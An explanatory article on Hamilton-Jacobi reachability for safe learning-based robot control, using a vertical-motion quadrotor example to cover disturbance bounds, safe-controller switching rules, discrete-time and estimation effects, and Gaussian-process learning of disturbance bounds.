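# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with learned disturbance bounds at unvisited safety boundaries

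## Safe sets under worst-case disturbances

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a control theory method for computing the states from which a machine can avoid failure indefinitely, given an approximate model of its motion and a limit on the model's error. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and route planning for large groups of drones among its uses. The method is also used to protect robots while they learn.

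A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on real hardware some of those results are collisions. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes one robot that swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning and another that drove its elbow into a camera. *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) describes a more serious accident in 1967, when an adaptive controller on NASA's X-15 rocket plane began to oscillate and the pilot could not pull out of a dive. The aircraft broke apart and the pilot died. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a robot built for learning research, lists as one condition for learning on hardware that random exploration must not damage the robot.

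Researchers long met this requirement by making the test setting safe. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, mention a trained pilot ready to take over a helicopter, an empty test track for a sliding car, and a net around an aerobatic quadrotor. None of these carries over to a robot working in an ordinary building. Training in simulation first helps, but even small differences between the simulator and the real machine can disrupt a learned policy. Fisac and colleagues start from the observation that designers always have partial knowledge of how their robot moves. Their safety analysis takes the approximate model, adds an explicit allowance for its error, and determines which guarantees still hold.

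### States, disturbances and invariant sets

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant, and the *control* u is whatever the controller can set. A running example will make this concrete. Take a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that moves only up and down. Its state has two entries, the altitude h and the descent speed v, and its control is the thrust. Suppose that full thrust beats gravity by 6 m/s²; this is the vehicle's *control authority*. The model is then

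ḣ = −v,  v̇ = −(a + d),

where the dot means rate of change, a is the net upward acceleration from thrust and gravity (at most 6), and d is the *disturbance*: the difference between the real dynamics and the model, here an upward acceleration if positive and a downward one if negative. For a general system the same statement reads ẋ = f(x, u, d), with f known and d unknown.

Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function of the state, d(x), which they assume changes at a limited rate across states. It represents drag, manufacturing tolerances, the behaviour of air near surfaces and anything else the designer left out of the model. Because d(x) is unknown, the analysis uses a *disturbance bound*, the set of values that the computation allows d to take at each state. The simplest bound is constant, with d between −D and +D everywhere. Fisac and colleagues used D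 = 1.5 m/s² in their first flight experiment.

The *constraint set* contains the states that the system is allowed to be in. In those flights it was every state with an altitude between the floor at 0 m and the ceiling at 2.8 m. A state in the constraint set can still be unsafe. A quadrotor 10 cm above the floor and descending at 3 m/s is in the set, but no thrust it can produce will keep it from hitting the floor. Akametalu gives the example of a car approaching a yellow traffic light. The driver can brake or accelerate, but for some combinations of speed and distance the car will be in the intersection on red whatever the driver does.

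Requiring the safe set to be *robust controlled invariant* excludes such states. A set of states has this property if some control policy keeps every trajectory that starts in the set inside it forever, for every disturbance within the bound. The *safe set* is the largest such set inside the constraint set.

Trajectories are continuous, so the state can leave such a set only through its edge. The controller therefore has to choose particular actions only at the edge and can take any action in the interior. This makes the idea attractive for learning, since a switching rule can let the learner choose the action almost everywhere. We can also use a local test instead of checking infinitely many trajectories. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the test for systems without disturbances. At every point on the edge, some control must move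 the state into the set or along the edge. With disturbances, that control must work for every value of d within the bound.

### The game between controller and disturbance

The local test checks a candidate set but does not produce one. To find the safe set, control theorists set up a game.

Let l(x) be the margin to the constraints, positive inside the constraint set and negative outside. For the quadrotor, it is the smaller of the height above the floor and the gap below the ceiling. The smallest margin along a trajectory, over all future time, is negative exactly when the vehicle leaves the constraint set at some point. In the game, the controller picks u to make this smallest margin as large as possible, while the disturbance picks values within the bound to make it as small as possible. The *safety value* V(x) is the result when both play optimally from state x, and the safe set is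 the set of states where V(x) is zero or more.

Whether the system can avoid failure from its current state is a yes-or-no question. Bansal and colleagues point out that the game turns it into a question about a quantity, the safety value, which calculus can handle. All states with the same safety value form a *level set*, and the edge of the safe set is the level set at zero.

The rules must also specify what the controller and the disturbance each know when they act. The usual convention lets the disturbance depend on the control at the same instant, but not on later controls. This gives the disturbance an advantage, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the resulting notion of safety as conservative for that reason. Although wind does not react to motor commands, Bansal and colleagues justify the convention on the grounds that one of the possible disturbances will happen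 to be the worst for the control in use, and a guarantee has to cover it. In the quadrotor model, the advantage has no effect on the value because thrust and disturbance add. Fisac and colleagues note that in this situation the value would be the same if the controller had the advantage instead.

The adversary is a more serious source of caution. The real d(x) is one fixed function, while the game covers every function and every time-varying gust within the bound. Some of those gust sequences may be physically impossible. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that worst-case analysis can be excessively conservative for this kind of reason, and suggest probabilistic models as more reasonable for many systems. Worst-case analysis, however, needs no probabilities, and its guarantee holds without exception if the bound is right.

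### The equation and its terms

The safety value satisfies an equation known as the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. For a game that ends at time T it reads

0 = min { l(x) − V(x,t),  ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ( ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) ) },

with V(x,T) = l(x).

The end condition sets V equal to the present margin, because when no time remains, the smallest future margin is the present one. V is then computed backwards in time from this condition. As the horizon T grows, V inside the safe set stops depending on t and becomes V(x), the value of the infinite-horizon game.

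The first term, l(x) − V(x,t), is never negative, because the smallest margin over the future cannot exceed the margin now. The second term is the rate at which the safety value changes as the system moves. The factor ∂V/∂x gives the direction in which safety improves fastest, f gives the direction in which the state moves, and their product measures how closely the two directions align. The maximum over u and the minimum over d mean that the rate is computed for the best control against the worst disturbance.

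The outer minimum is zero, so at every state the smaller of the two terms is zero. If the worst moment still lies ahead, V is below l and the first term is positive, so the second must be zero and the safety value stays constant along the trajectory under perfect play. If the worst moment is now, V equals l, and the second term may be positive because the system is already moving away from danger. The safety value does not have to fall in either case. The control that attains the maximum at each state defines the *safe controller*, so a single computation gives both the safe set and a policy for staying in it.

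V usually has creases where its derivative does not exist, for instance where the nearer threat changes from floor to ceiling. Mathematicians therefore interpret the equation in a weaker sense, in which it still has a unique solution, called the "viscosity solution".

### Solving it on a grid

Only a few systems have a formula for V. For the rest, engineers lay a grid of points over the state space and compute V at each point. Akametalu describes a version that needs no calculus:

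1. Set the value at every grid point to its present margin l(x).
2. At each point, use the model to move the state forward by one short time step, for each available control and each disturbance within the bound. Estimate the value at the landing place from the grid points around it.
3. Keep the result of the best control against the worst disturbance. If the present margin is smaller, keep that instead.
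4. Repeat the last two steps until the values stop changing.

With D = 1.5 and time steps of 0.1 s, the quadrotor at 1.0 m, descending at 3 m/s, starts with a value of 1.0. One step of full thrust against the worst disturbance brings it to 0.70 m and 2.55 m/s, so the first round lowers the value to 0.70. The second round lowers it to about 0.45, and after seven rounds it settles near −0.16, ignoring interpolation error between grid points. The exact value is 0. The difference comes from the coarse time step and shrinks toward zero as the steps get shorter.

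The number of grid points limits this method. With 50 points per variable, two variables need 2,500 points and six need more than 15 billion. Each further variable multiplies storage and computing time by 50. Wang and colleagues computed a safe set for a car model with five variables on a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million, and could use only 13 points for the speed. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables, as do Ganai and colleagues. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a computation for a six-variable vehicle on a racetrack that took more than 115 hours even after the researchers coarsened the grid. The controller that used the result still crashed because the coarse values were too imprecise.

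Faster hardware raises the limit only a little. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable, and in 0.22 seconds with 51. The finer grid has about seven times as many points but takes about fourteen times as long, partly because finer grids also require shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen state that the exponential growth remains. Neural networks can avoid the grid, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate safety values for problems with up to 80 variables. However, the purpose of the computation is to certify safety, and a network's answer is harder to certify than a grid's.

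A full description of a quadrotor's motion takes twelve variables (position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation), far too many to compute on a grid. Fisac and colleagues therefore analysed a point mass with two, altitude and vertical speed. Any effect of the other ten variables on the vertical motion becomes part of the disturbance d. So the disturbance in these frameworks has to cover both drag and the physics that the designer removed to make the problem solvable. Some of that physics, such as thrust lost when the vehicle tilts, is not strictly a function of altitude and vertical speed.

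### A quadrotor above a floor

The floor side of the altitude example is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the vehicle is descending at speed v. The best control is full thrust, and the worst disturbance is a steady downward push of D. Together they slow the descent at 6 − D. The vehicle stops after v/(6 − D) seconds and covers v²/(2(6 − D)) metres on the way. It misses the floor if it has at least that much height:

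h ≥ v² / (2(6 − D)).

The safety value with respect to the floor is the height left over at the lowest point, V = h − v²/(2(6 − D)) for a descending vehicle and V = h for one that hovers or climbs. This formula passes the test of the equation above. During the descent the height shrinks at rate v, and under full thrust and the worst disturbance the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so V stays constant. Drawn with speed on one axis and altitude on the other, the edge of the safe set is a parabola, and the other level sets are copies of it higher up. (The ceiling adds a similar condition for climbing states, with gravity as the brake.)

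At a descent speed of 3 m/s the choice of D has these consequences:

| Disturbance bound D (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Height needed at 3 m/s (m) | Share of a 2.8 m room still allowed at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.82 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 46% |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | none |

The height needed grows slowly at first and then very fast, because it is inversely proportional to 6 − D. Raising the bound from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 18 cm, while raising it from 4.5 to 5.5 adds 6 m. At D = 6, full thrust can only cancel the worst disturbance, so the vehicle cannot stop a descent and only hovering and climbing states are safe. Above 6, the worst disturbance drags the vehicle to the floor from any height, so the safe set is empty.

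*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) reports the same effect for a system of the same form, with a control of at most 1 and a disturbance of at most 0.5. The computed safe set was smaller with the disturbance than without it. This agrees with the stopping-distance arithmetic, since the disturbance halves the guaranteed braking and so doubles the distance needed to stop.

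All of this holds only if the bound is right. Suppose that the designer chose D = 0.5 but the air near the floor pushes the vehicle down at 3 m/s². The vehicle descends at 3 m/s, reaches the computed edge of the safe set at 0.82 m and applies full thrust, as the analysis prescribes. It slows at 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 5.5 m/s², so it needs 1.5 m to stop and hits the floor at about 2 m/s. The computed safety value at 0.82 m is 0, which means just safe, so it gives no warning. The right bound would have given −0.68. The more careful choice of D = 1.5 also fails, because the vehicle starts to brake at 1.0 m and hits the floor at about 1.7 m/s.

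Choosing a D large enough to be beyond doubt restricts what the robot can learn. For the quadrotor, that might mean a D of 4.5, which would rule out descending at 3 m/s anywhere in the room and leave the learner little practice at the manoeuvres it is supposed to learn. Using a single constant makes this worse, because the most disturbed spot in the room sets the limit everywhere. Fisac and colleagues conclude that the bound should be as tight as possible while still containing the real disturbance, and they propose estimating it from flight data with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A designer who has to fix D beforehand is in a worse position, risking either a bound so wide that it forbids most of the states the robot could learn from or one so narrow that the safety guarantee holds for the model but not for the vehicle.

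## Switching to the safe controller at the edge of the safe set

A supervisor combines the safety value V(x) and the safe controller with the learner through the *switching rule*, which decides at each moment which action reaches the motors:

action = the learner's, if V(x) > 0
action = the safe controller's, otherwise.

Fisac and colleagues stored V and the safe controller's actions as tables, so applying the rule in flight required only a look-up. When the quadrotor with D = 1.5 m/s² descends at 3 m/s, the learner sets the thrust above 1.0 m. At 1.0 m the supervisor overrides the learner with full thrust, then returns control to it as soon as the safety value is positive again.

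Control theorists call such a rule *least restrictive*, because a supervisor that let the learner go any further would be giving up the guarantee.

### Why acting at the edge is enough

Because trajectories are continuous, the state can leave the safe set only through its edge, where V is zero. There the safe controller keeps V from decreasing under any disturbance within the bound, so V never falls below zero.

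The altitude example shows this in numbers. For a descending vehicle V = h − v²/(2(6 − D)), and putting the model into this formula gives the rate at which V changes:

V̇ = v · [ (a + d)/(6 − D) − 1 ].

Under full thrust, a is 6 and V changes at the rate v(d + D)/(6 − D). This rate is zero or more as long as the downward push stays within the bound, meaning d is at least −D. If the push is stronger, V falls even at full thrust, which is why the vehicle in the earlier example hit the floor when its D was too small.

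The argument puts no condition on what happens while V is positive. The learner may let V fall at any rate, change its policy at any instant, or choose actions at random. It can be a neural network or a few adjustable gains, and it needs no proof of convergence. Fisac and colleagues list this modularity among the properties that any general framework for safe learning should have. However, the guarantee covers only safety, so a perfectly supervised learner may still learn nothing.

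The supervisor could also interfere less at the edge by picking the action closest to the learner's among those that keep V from falling. Fisac and colleagues note that this would have been enough in principle, but they preferred the safe controller because it gives the greatest predicted increase in V, which is useful if the model might be wrong. (They also let the supervisor step in when its confidence in the bound drops.) For a quadrotor descending at the edge, both options give full thrust, since only that holds V steady against the worst disturbance.

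### The first framework and a flight from free fall

An early version of this arrangement is called Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, describe it as a framework that wraps a reinforcement learning controller, which improves by trial and error, inside a second controller derived from reachability analysis.

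Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, demonstrated the framework on a simulated inverted pendulum and then on real vehicles. A quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle with unknown but bounded dynamics in its camera's field of view while learning a model of the vehicle's motion. Failure meant losing sight of the vehicle rather than crashing, but the switching rule works the same way for both. The example also shows why a learner needs freedom inside the safe set, because a quadrotor that only kept the vehicle in view could not choose which observations to collect.

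In a harsher test of the rule, Fisac and colleagues had a quadrotor start learning in mid-air with an untrained controller. They used a policy gradient algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a policy's weights in the direction that lowers a loss function. The policy computed thrust as a weighted sum of position and velocity errors, with separate weights for climbing and descending because the rotors may behave differently in each. All the weights started at zero. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle level, and a motion capture system measured its state. The disturbance bound stayed at ±1.5 m/s² throughout, and the supervisor used the plain switching rule without checking the bound. The task was to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m, near the middle of the room, and at 0.1 m, just above the floor.

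The learner's weights started at zero, so its first command was zero thrust and the vehicle fell. In the running example, a quadrotor dropped from 1.5 m reaches the edge of the safe set after 0.31 seconds, at a height of 1.03 m and a speed of 3.0 m/s. In the real flight, the supervisor commanded full thrust at the edge, and the vehicle slowed and hovered a small distance above the floor. The learner had little success at first when it regained control. At about 40 seconds it climbed towards the reference altitude, and by 60 seconds it was roughly tracking the reference. The vehicle never crashed during the flight, and after 60 seconds the supervisor intervened only during the steep descents.

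This is good evidence that the rule can keep a learner safe from the worst possible start, but weaker evidence that the bound is correct. We would expect no crash if the real disturbance stayed within ±1.5 m/s², but also if it exceeded the bound upward, because an upward disturbance does no harm near the floor.

### Chattering and uninformative data

In the seconds after the fall, the vehicle *chattered*, meaning control switched rapidly between the learner and the safe controller near the edge of the safe set. This follows from the formula for V̇. The safe controller is designed for a downward push of 1.5 m/s². If the real push is weaker, full thrust brakes harder than assumed, V rises above zero, and the rule returns control to the learner. An untrained learner cuts the thrust again, and V drops back to zero within moments.

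The same formula gives the share of time that each controller is in control. With no disturbance, a descending vehicle stays on the edge if its net upward acceleration averages 4.5 m/s². Full thrust provides 6 m/s² and zero thrust provides −9.8 m/s², so the supervisor has to be in control about 90% of the time, and the learner is in control for the other 10%, in short intervals.

Those fragments matter because the algorithm was *on-policy*, meaning that it judges a policy by what happens while that policy is in control. During an override, the measurements show the effect of full thrust, and Fisac and colleagues call them uninformative about the learner's own commands. If the learner had commanded zero thrust and treated the measurements as the result of that command, it would wrongly conclude that zero thrust slows the vehicle. An *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from another controller's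 actions, could at least use the data to learn what full thrust does.

Part of the trouble is that the learner's cost contains only the tracking error. Nothing in it discourages a policy from running into the edge again and again. Akametalu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, which is to add the safety value to the cost:

new cost = tracking cost − χ log V(x),

where χ is a small positive weight. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as V approaches zero, so the cost grows without limit at the edge, while deep inside the safe set it hardly changes. For the quadrotor, a drop in V from 1.0 to 0.9 m adds about 0.1χ, and a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 m adds about 0.7χ. The learner also needs to know in which direction V increases, but the reachability computation has already produced that derivative. The added term therefore costs very little to compute.

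They tested it in simulation on a cart with a hinged pole. A motor could push the cart with up to 25 N in either direction, and the safety computation allowed for a disturbance of up to 5 N. The learner had to swing the pole from hanging to upright and balance it with the cart 0.25 m from the centre of the track, without running off either end, 0.5 m from the centre. In a 100-second run with χ = 0.002, the learner mastered the swing-up sooner than the same algorithm without the term, and the supervisor intervened less.

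The comparison covers a single simulated machine, so the size of the gain on other machines is unknown. Some gain is plausible for any on-policy learner, since fewer overrides leave it more data from its own actions. The term cannot replace the switching rule, because a learner with zero weights in mid-air would still fall; it has to incur the penalty before it can respond to it. The term also steers the robot away from the edge of the safe set, where measurements of the disturbance would be most useful.

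### Controllers that act at intervals

The proof assumes that the safe controller takes over the instant V reaches zero. But a computer reads the state and sets the controls only at intervals, so the learner's last command stays in effect between readings.

Suppose the supervisor checks the quadrotor ten times per second and finds it just above 1.0 m, descending at 3 m/s. The safety value V is barely positive, so the learner keeps control and cuts the thrust. At the next check the vehicle is at 0.65 m, falling at 4.0 m/s, and V is −1.1 m. Even without disturbance, full thrust cannot prevent an impact at 2.8 m/s. With a hundred checks per second, V at the next check would be only −0.10 m, and the vehicle would still stop in time as long as the real downward push stayed below about 1 m/s².

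Engineers usually deal with this by switching early, when V falls below a small positive number that they tune by hand. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, computes the margin instead. The method enlarges the unsafe set to include every state from which some control and some disturbance within the bound could bring the system into the original unsafe set within one interval. The supervisor takes over as soon as a reading falls in the enlarged set.

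Existing solvers can do the computation if they start from V instead of the margin l(x), run backwards for only one interval, and let the control work against safety, because the learner might choose the worst possible action during that interval. For the quadrotor at 3 m/s and ten checks per second, this raises the switching height from 1.0 m to 2.25 m. The learner could then descend at that speed in only 20% of the room, down from 64%. At a hundred checks per second, the switching height is 1.11 m and the figure is 60%. A slow control loop can therefore restrict the learner as much as a very cautious disturbance bound.

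Borquez tested the method on a simulated car that drove at a constant 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles, under a planner that ignored them. The supervisor knew the exact state and had an exact model, so that any failures would come from the timing as far as possible. Each setting had 100 runs:

| Interval between control updates (s) | Safe runs, ordinary edge | Safe runs, expanded unsafe set |
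|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 86 |

The collisions in the left-hand results occurred even though every condition of the continuous-time guarantee was met except continuous time itself. The expansion prevents most of these collisions, and the remaining ones are shallower. At intervals of 0.2 s, the median depth to which the car entered an obstacle fell from 28 to 6 mm.

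Yet 14% to 33% of runs still failed, although Borquez gives a proof that the method is safe. The proof shows that the supervisor always takes over before the car crosses the original edge. It then relies on the continuous-time result that the safe controller can hold the car outside. But the safe controller also acts at intervals. It chooses the right steering command for each reading and keeps it until the next one, when a different command may be right. Borquez attributes the failures to this mismatch and concludes that the method provides no guarantee. Numerical error may also contribute, since the typical penetration with the expanded set was smaller than the 2 cm grid spacing.

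It also seems odd that the expanded set did better at longer intervals. Borquez's likely explanation is that the expansion allows for a planner that takes the worst possible actions for the whole interval, while the real planner was careless but not adversarial. The surplus margin grows with the interval and offsets some of the other errors.

### States that the robot can only estimate

The switching rule also requires the state x. A motion capture system tracked the quadrotor in the free-fall flight, but a robot outside the laboratory has to estimate its state from noisy sensors. Even small estimation errors matter at the edge of the safe set. If the quadrotor is descending at 3.3 m/s but estimates 3.0 m/s, it needs 1.21 m to stop under the worst disturbance, and the supervisor will not switch until only 1.0 m remains.

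*Estimation-Aware Reachability* gives two reasons why applying the ordinary switching rule to the estimated state is unsound. The real state may already be past the edge when the estimate reaches it. The estimation error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may be too small later.

The paper defines the safety game over what the robot knows instead of over the real state. The game's state consists of the variables the robot knows exactly, its estimates of the others, and the *covariance*, a table of numbers that describes how uncertain those estimates are. Besides the physical disturbance, the adversary also chooses how far each sensor reading departs from the estimator's prediction, up to k standard deviations. The obstacle grows as well, by k standard deviations of the position error in the most uncertain direction.

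If the estimation errors follow a Gaussian distribution and the covariance is correct, a positive safety value means the real position is outside the obstacle with at least a certain probability, which in two dimensions is 1 − exp(−k²/2), or 86.5% for k = 2 and 98.9% for k = 3. This bound applies to each instant separately, so the chance of at least one collision over a whole trajectory can be much higher than at any single instant. The paper leaves a guarantee for whole trajectories to future work.

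In simulation the method did far better than this bound requires. The paper compares it with the ordinary rule and with a simpler fix, a constant safety margin sized for the largest uncertainty that the estimator might report. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, with k = 3:

| Simulated system | Ordinary rule on the estimate | Largest constant margin | Estimation-aware rule |
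|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle evading a pursuer | 24–30% | 4–7% | 0.1–2.5% |
| Quadrotor passing an obstacle in wind | 70.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Car with a distant position beacon | 61.3% | 0% | 0% |

The quadrotor and car were each tested in 2,000 runs per method, and the ranges for the pursuit come from different levels of initial uncertainty. With k = 2, the quadrotor using the estimation-aware rule collided in 1.55% of runs. The ordinary rule failed mainly because it acted late. It first intervened when the quadrotor was 0.78 m from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, whereas the estimation-aware rule with k = 3 intervened at 1.41 m.

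For the quadrotor and the car, the constant margin was as safe as the estimation-aware rule, so in those cases the rule's larger computation mainly gives the other controller more freedom. The car's supervisor was active in 29% of time steps with the estimation-aware rule and 49% with the constant margin. In the pursuit, the estimation-aware rule was clearly safer, but it stepped in during 91 to 100% of runs, and the area it treated as unsafe was on average 14 to 37 times as large as in the ordinary game. The paper attributes this to deliberately large sensor noise and an adversary that always picks the most harmful reading. A learner under such a supervisor would have little room to practise.

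The new variables also make the game harder to solve. The planar quadrotor goes from six variables to nine, too many to solve on a grid, so the paper approximates the safety value with a neural network. One slice of the pursuit game could be solved on a grid, and there the network classified as safe between 4 and 8.5% of the states that were unsafe in the grid solution.

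## Learning the disturbance bound and recomputing the safe set

Every guarantee so far depends on a disturbance bound that the designer chose before the flight. Gillula and Tomlin let the robot estimate the bound instead. Iterated Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability models how the disturbance varies with the state and periodically uses that model to recompute the safe set while learning continues. In their test, a real quadrotor stayed safe while learning an altitude controller that outperformed their hand-tuned one. To their knowledge, this was the first algorithm in robotics to learn worst-case disturbances online to guarantee safety.

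They expected the resulting safe set to be neither too loose nor too cautious, because it would depend only on how the vehicle actually behaved. That requires a sound way to turn a limited number of noisy measurements into a bound for every state. Akametalu and colleagues, who took up the method in 2014, found that it lacked a principled way to handle outliers, noise, interpolation between measured states and extrapolation beyond them. For example, if a designer used the largest disturbance measured so far as the bound, one faulty reading would widen it permanently, ordinary sensor noise would gradually widen it further, and the designer would still have to guess how large the disturbance might be where the vehicle had not flown.

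Akametalu and colleagues used a Gaussian process for this step, as did Fisac and colleagues after them. The whole loop then runs as follows:

1. Measure how fast the state is changing.
2. Subtract the rate of change that the model predicts for the current state and control.
3. Store the remainder, called the *residual*, as a sample of d(x) at that state.
4. Fit a Gaussian process to the samples.
5. Convert it into an interval of possible disturbances at each grid point.
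6. Solve the game again with these intervals as the disturbance bound.
7. Replace the old safety value and safe controller with the new ones.

### Measuring the residual

In the altitude example the model is v̇ = −(a + d), so the residual is

d̂ = −v̇ − a.

Suppose the vehicle brakes at full thrust and its descent speed drops from 3.00 to 2.45 m/s in 0.1 s. Its deceleration is 5.5 m/s², but the model predicts 6 m/s². The residual is therefore −0.5 m/s², a downward push.

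Robots rarely measure acceleration this cleanly. If the vehicle estimates it from the difference between two speed readings, each with a typical error of 0.01 m/s, the residual has a typical error of 0.14 m/s² when the readings are 0.1 s apart. At 0.01 s apart, the error is 1.4 m/s², almost as large as the 1.5 m/s² bound in the free-fall flight. The longer interval reduces the noise but averages the disturbance over more of the room, about 27 cm.

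The residual also contains every error in the model of the vehicle's own thrust. Fisac and colleagues calibrated that model by measuring on a scale how much lighter the quadrotor became at each thrust command. If such a calibration overstates the thrust by 5%, the residual will show a false downward acceleration of 0.49 m/s² in hover and 0.79 m/s² at full thrust. The framework assumes that the disturbance does not depend on the control, so it allows only one value per state. This could matter for safety, because a learner may collect most of its samples near hover thrust, whereas the safe controller brakes at full thrust. Fisac and colleagues made the assumption to simplify the presentation and state that their theory extends to control-dependent disturbances.

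### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function d(x) as random. Before any measurements, the disturbance at each state has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_f, the *signal scale*. A function called the *kernel* specifies how closely the disturbances at two states are related. Fisac and colleagues chose the squared exponential kernel, which for the quadrotor is

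k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp( −(h − h′)²/(2ℓ_h²) − (v − v′)²/(2ℓ_v²) ).

Here ℓ_h and ℓ_v are the *length scales*, the distances in altitude and speed over which the disturbance changes appreciably. Two states much closer together than this have almost the same disturbance, and the disturbances at states several length scales apart are nearly independent. (The published formula omits the minus sign, without which the most distant states would be the most closely related.)

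Each residual is the real disturbance at its state plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_n. Given N residuals, the rules of probability yield a new Gaussian distribution for the disturbance at every state x, with

mean: d̄(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ d̂

variance: σ²(x) = σ_f² − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here d̂ is the vector of residuals, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each measured state, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured states, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the residuals in which nearby samples usually count most. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so ten samples from nearly the same state count less than ten from different states. The variance is σ_f², its value before any data, minus the reduction at x due to the samples.

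A single sample shows how this works. Let the signal scale be 1 m/s², the noise 0.3 m/s² and the length scale in altitude 0.5 m, and suppose that the vehicle measures a residual of −0.8 m/s² at a height of 1.5 m. At the same speed, the disturbance at nearby heights then has these distributions:

| Distance from the sample (m) | Mean (m/s²) | Standard deviation (m/s²) | 95% interval (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
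| 0 | −0.73 | 0.29 | −1.30 to −0.17 |
| 0.25 | −0.65 | 0.53 | −1.70 to 0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.81 | −2.04 to 1.15 |

Even at the sample, the mean is slightly smaller than the residual, because part of the reading may be noise. Farther from the sample, the mean moves back towards zero and the interval widens until it returns to the original ±1.96 m/s² far from all data.

The residuals affect the mean but not the variance, so the width of the interval depends on where the robot has measured, not on the values it measured. If the vehicle had measured −3 instead of −0.8 m/s², the first interval would have moved to between −3.32 and −2.19 m/s² without widening, even though such a reading strongly suggests that the signal scale is too small.

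Only a change in the settings can correct this. The usual way to choose them is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the signal scale, length scales and noise under which the recorded residuals would have been most probable. With C = K + σ_n² I, the quantity to maximise is

log p(d̂) = −½ d̂ᵀ C⁻¹ d̂ − ½ log det C − (N/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises settings under which the residuals are surprisingly large or irregular, and the second penalises settings so loose that almost any data would fit them. Roughly, disagreement between samples from nearly the same state raises the noise estimate, the distance over which samples begin to differ determines the length scale, and their overall size determines the signal scale. Fisac and colleagues repeat this fit whenever they compute a new bound, since repeating it after every measurement would take too long. They then compute the interval as if the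 fitted settings were exact, even if several quite different settings fit the data from a short flight almost equally well.

The assumption of independent noise can also make the interval too narrow. Suppose a gust pushes a hovering quadrotor down at 0.3 m/s² for one second while it takes 100 samples. A Gaussian process with a noise setting of 0.3 m/s² treats these as 100 independent measurements and gives an interval of only about ±0.06 m/s² around the gust's value. When the gust ends, the disturbance falls well outside that interval. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as a kernel input, so that old samples gradually lose their influence.

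### From the distribution to a new safe set

The learned bound at each state is the interval

[ d̄(x) − zσ(x), d̄(x) + zσ(x) ],

where z depends on the desired probability p that the interval contains the disturbance at that one state. For a single component and p = 95%, z is 1.96. If the disturbance has several components, such as wind along three axes, Fisac and colleagues model each with its own Gaussian process and use the product of the intervals, which is a box. All n components have to be inside their intervals at once, so each interval needs a probability of p^(1/n). For three components and p = 95% this is 98.3%, which raises z to 2.39. The box is simple but somewhat cautious, because it allows the adversary to choose the extreme value on every axis simultaneously.

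The bound is less cautious than it looks because the variance σ²(x) describes only uncertainty about the function d(x) and leaves out the noise σ_n. Leaving it out is correct if the noise comes only from the sensors, but the fit also treats short gusts as noise, and those push the vehicle. As samples accumulate, the interval can shrink to almost nothing while the gusts continue. Adding σ_n² to the variance would cover them but widen the bound, which for a noise setting of 0.3 m/s² could never be narrower than ±0.59 m/s².

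The reachability solver then recomputes the safety value, restricting the adversary at each grid point to the interval for that point. This can enlarge the safe set considerably. Suppose the downward push can reach 3 m/s² in the lowest half metre but only 0.5 m/s² above it. With a constant bound, the designer must assume 3 m/s² everywhere, and a quadrotor descending at 3 m/s needs 1.5 m to stop. With the state-dependent bound, it brakes at 5.5 m/s² until it is half a metre above the floor and at 3 m/s² below that, so it needs only 1.05 m. The share of a 2.8 m high room in which it may descend at that speed rises from 46% to 63%.

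A learned interval also need not be centred on zero. If the quadrotor learns that the air always pushes it up by 0.5 to 1.5 m/s², even the worst disturbance in the interval helps it brake. It then needs 0.69 m of height to stop from 3 m/s, compared with 0.75 m in still air. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) simulates a similar case, in which a fan on the floor blows a quadrotor upward at an average of up to 3 m/s². Once the vehicle had learned the direction of the wind, the new safe set allowed it to fly close to the floor again, although such a set depends on the fan staying on.

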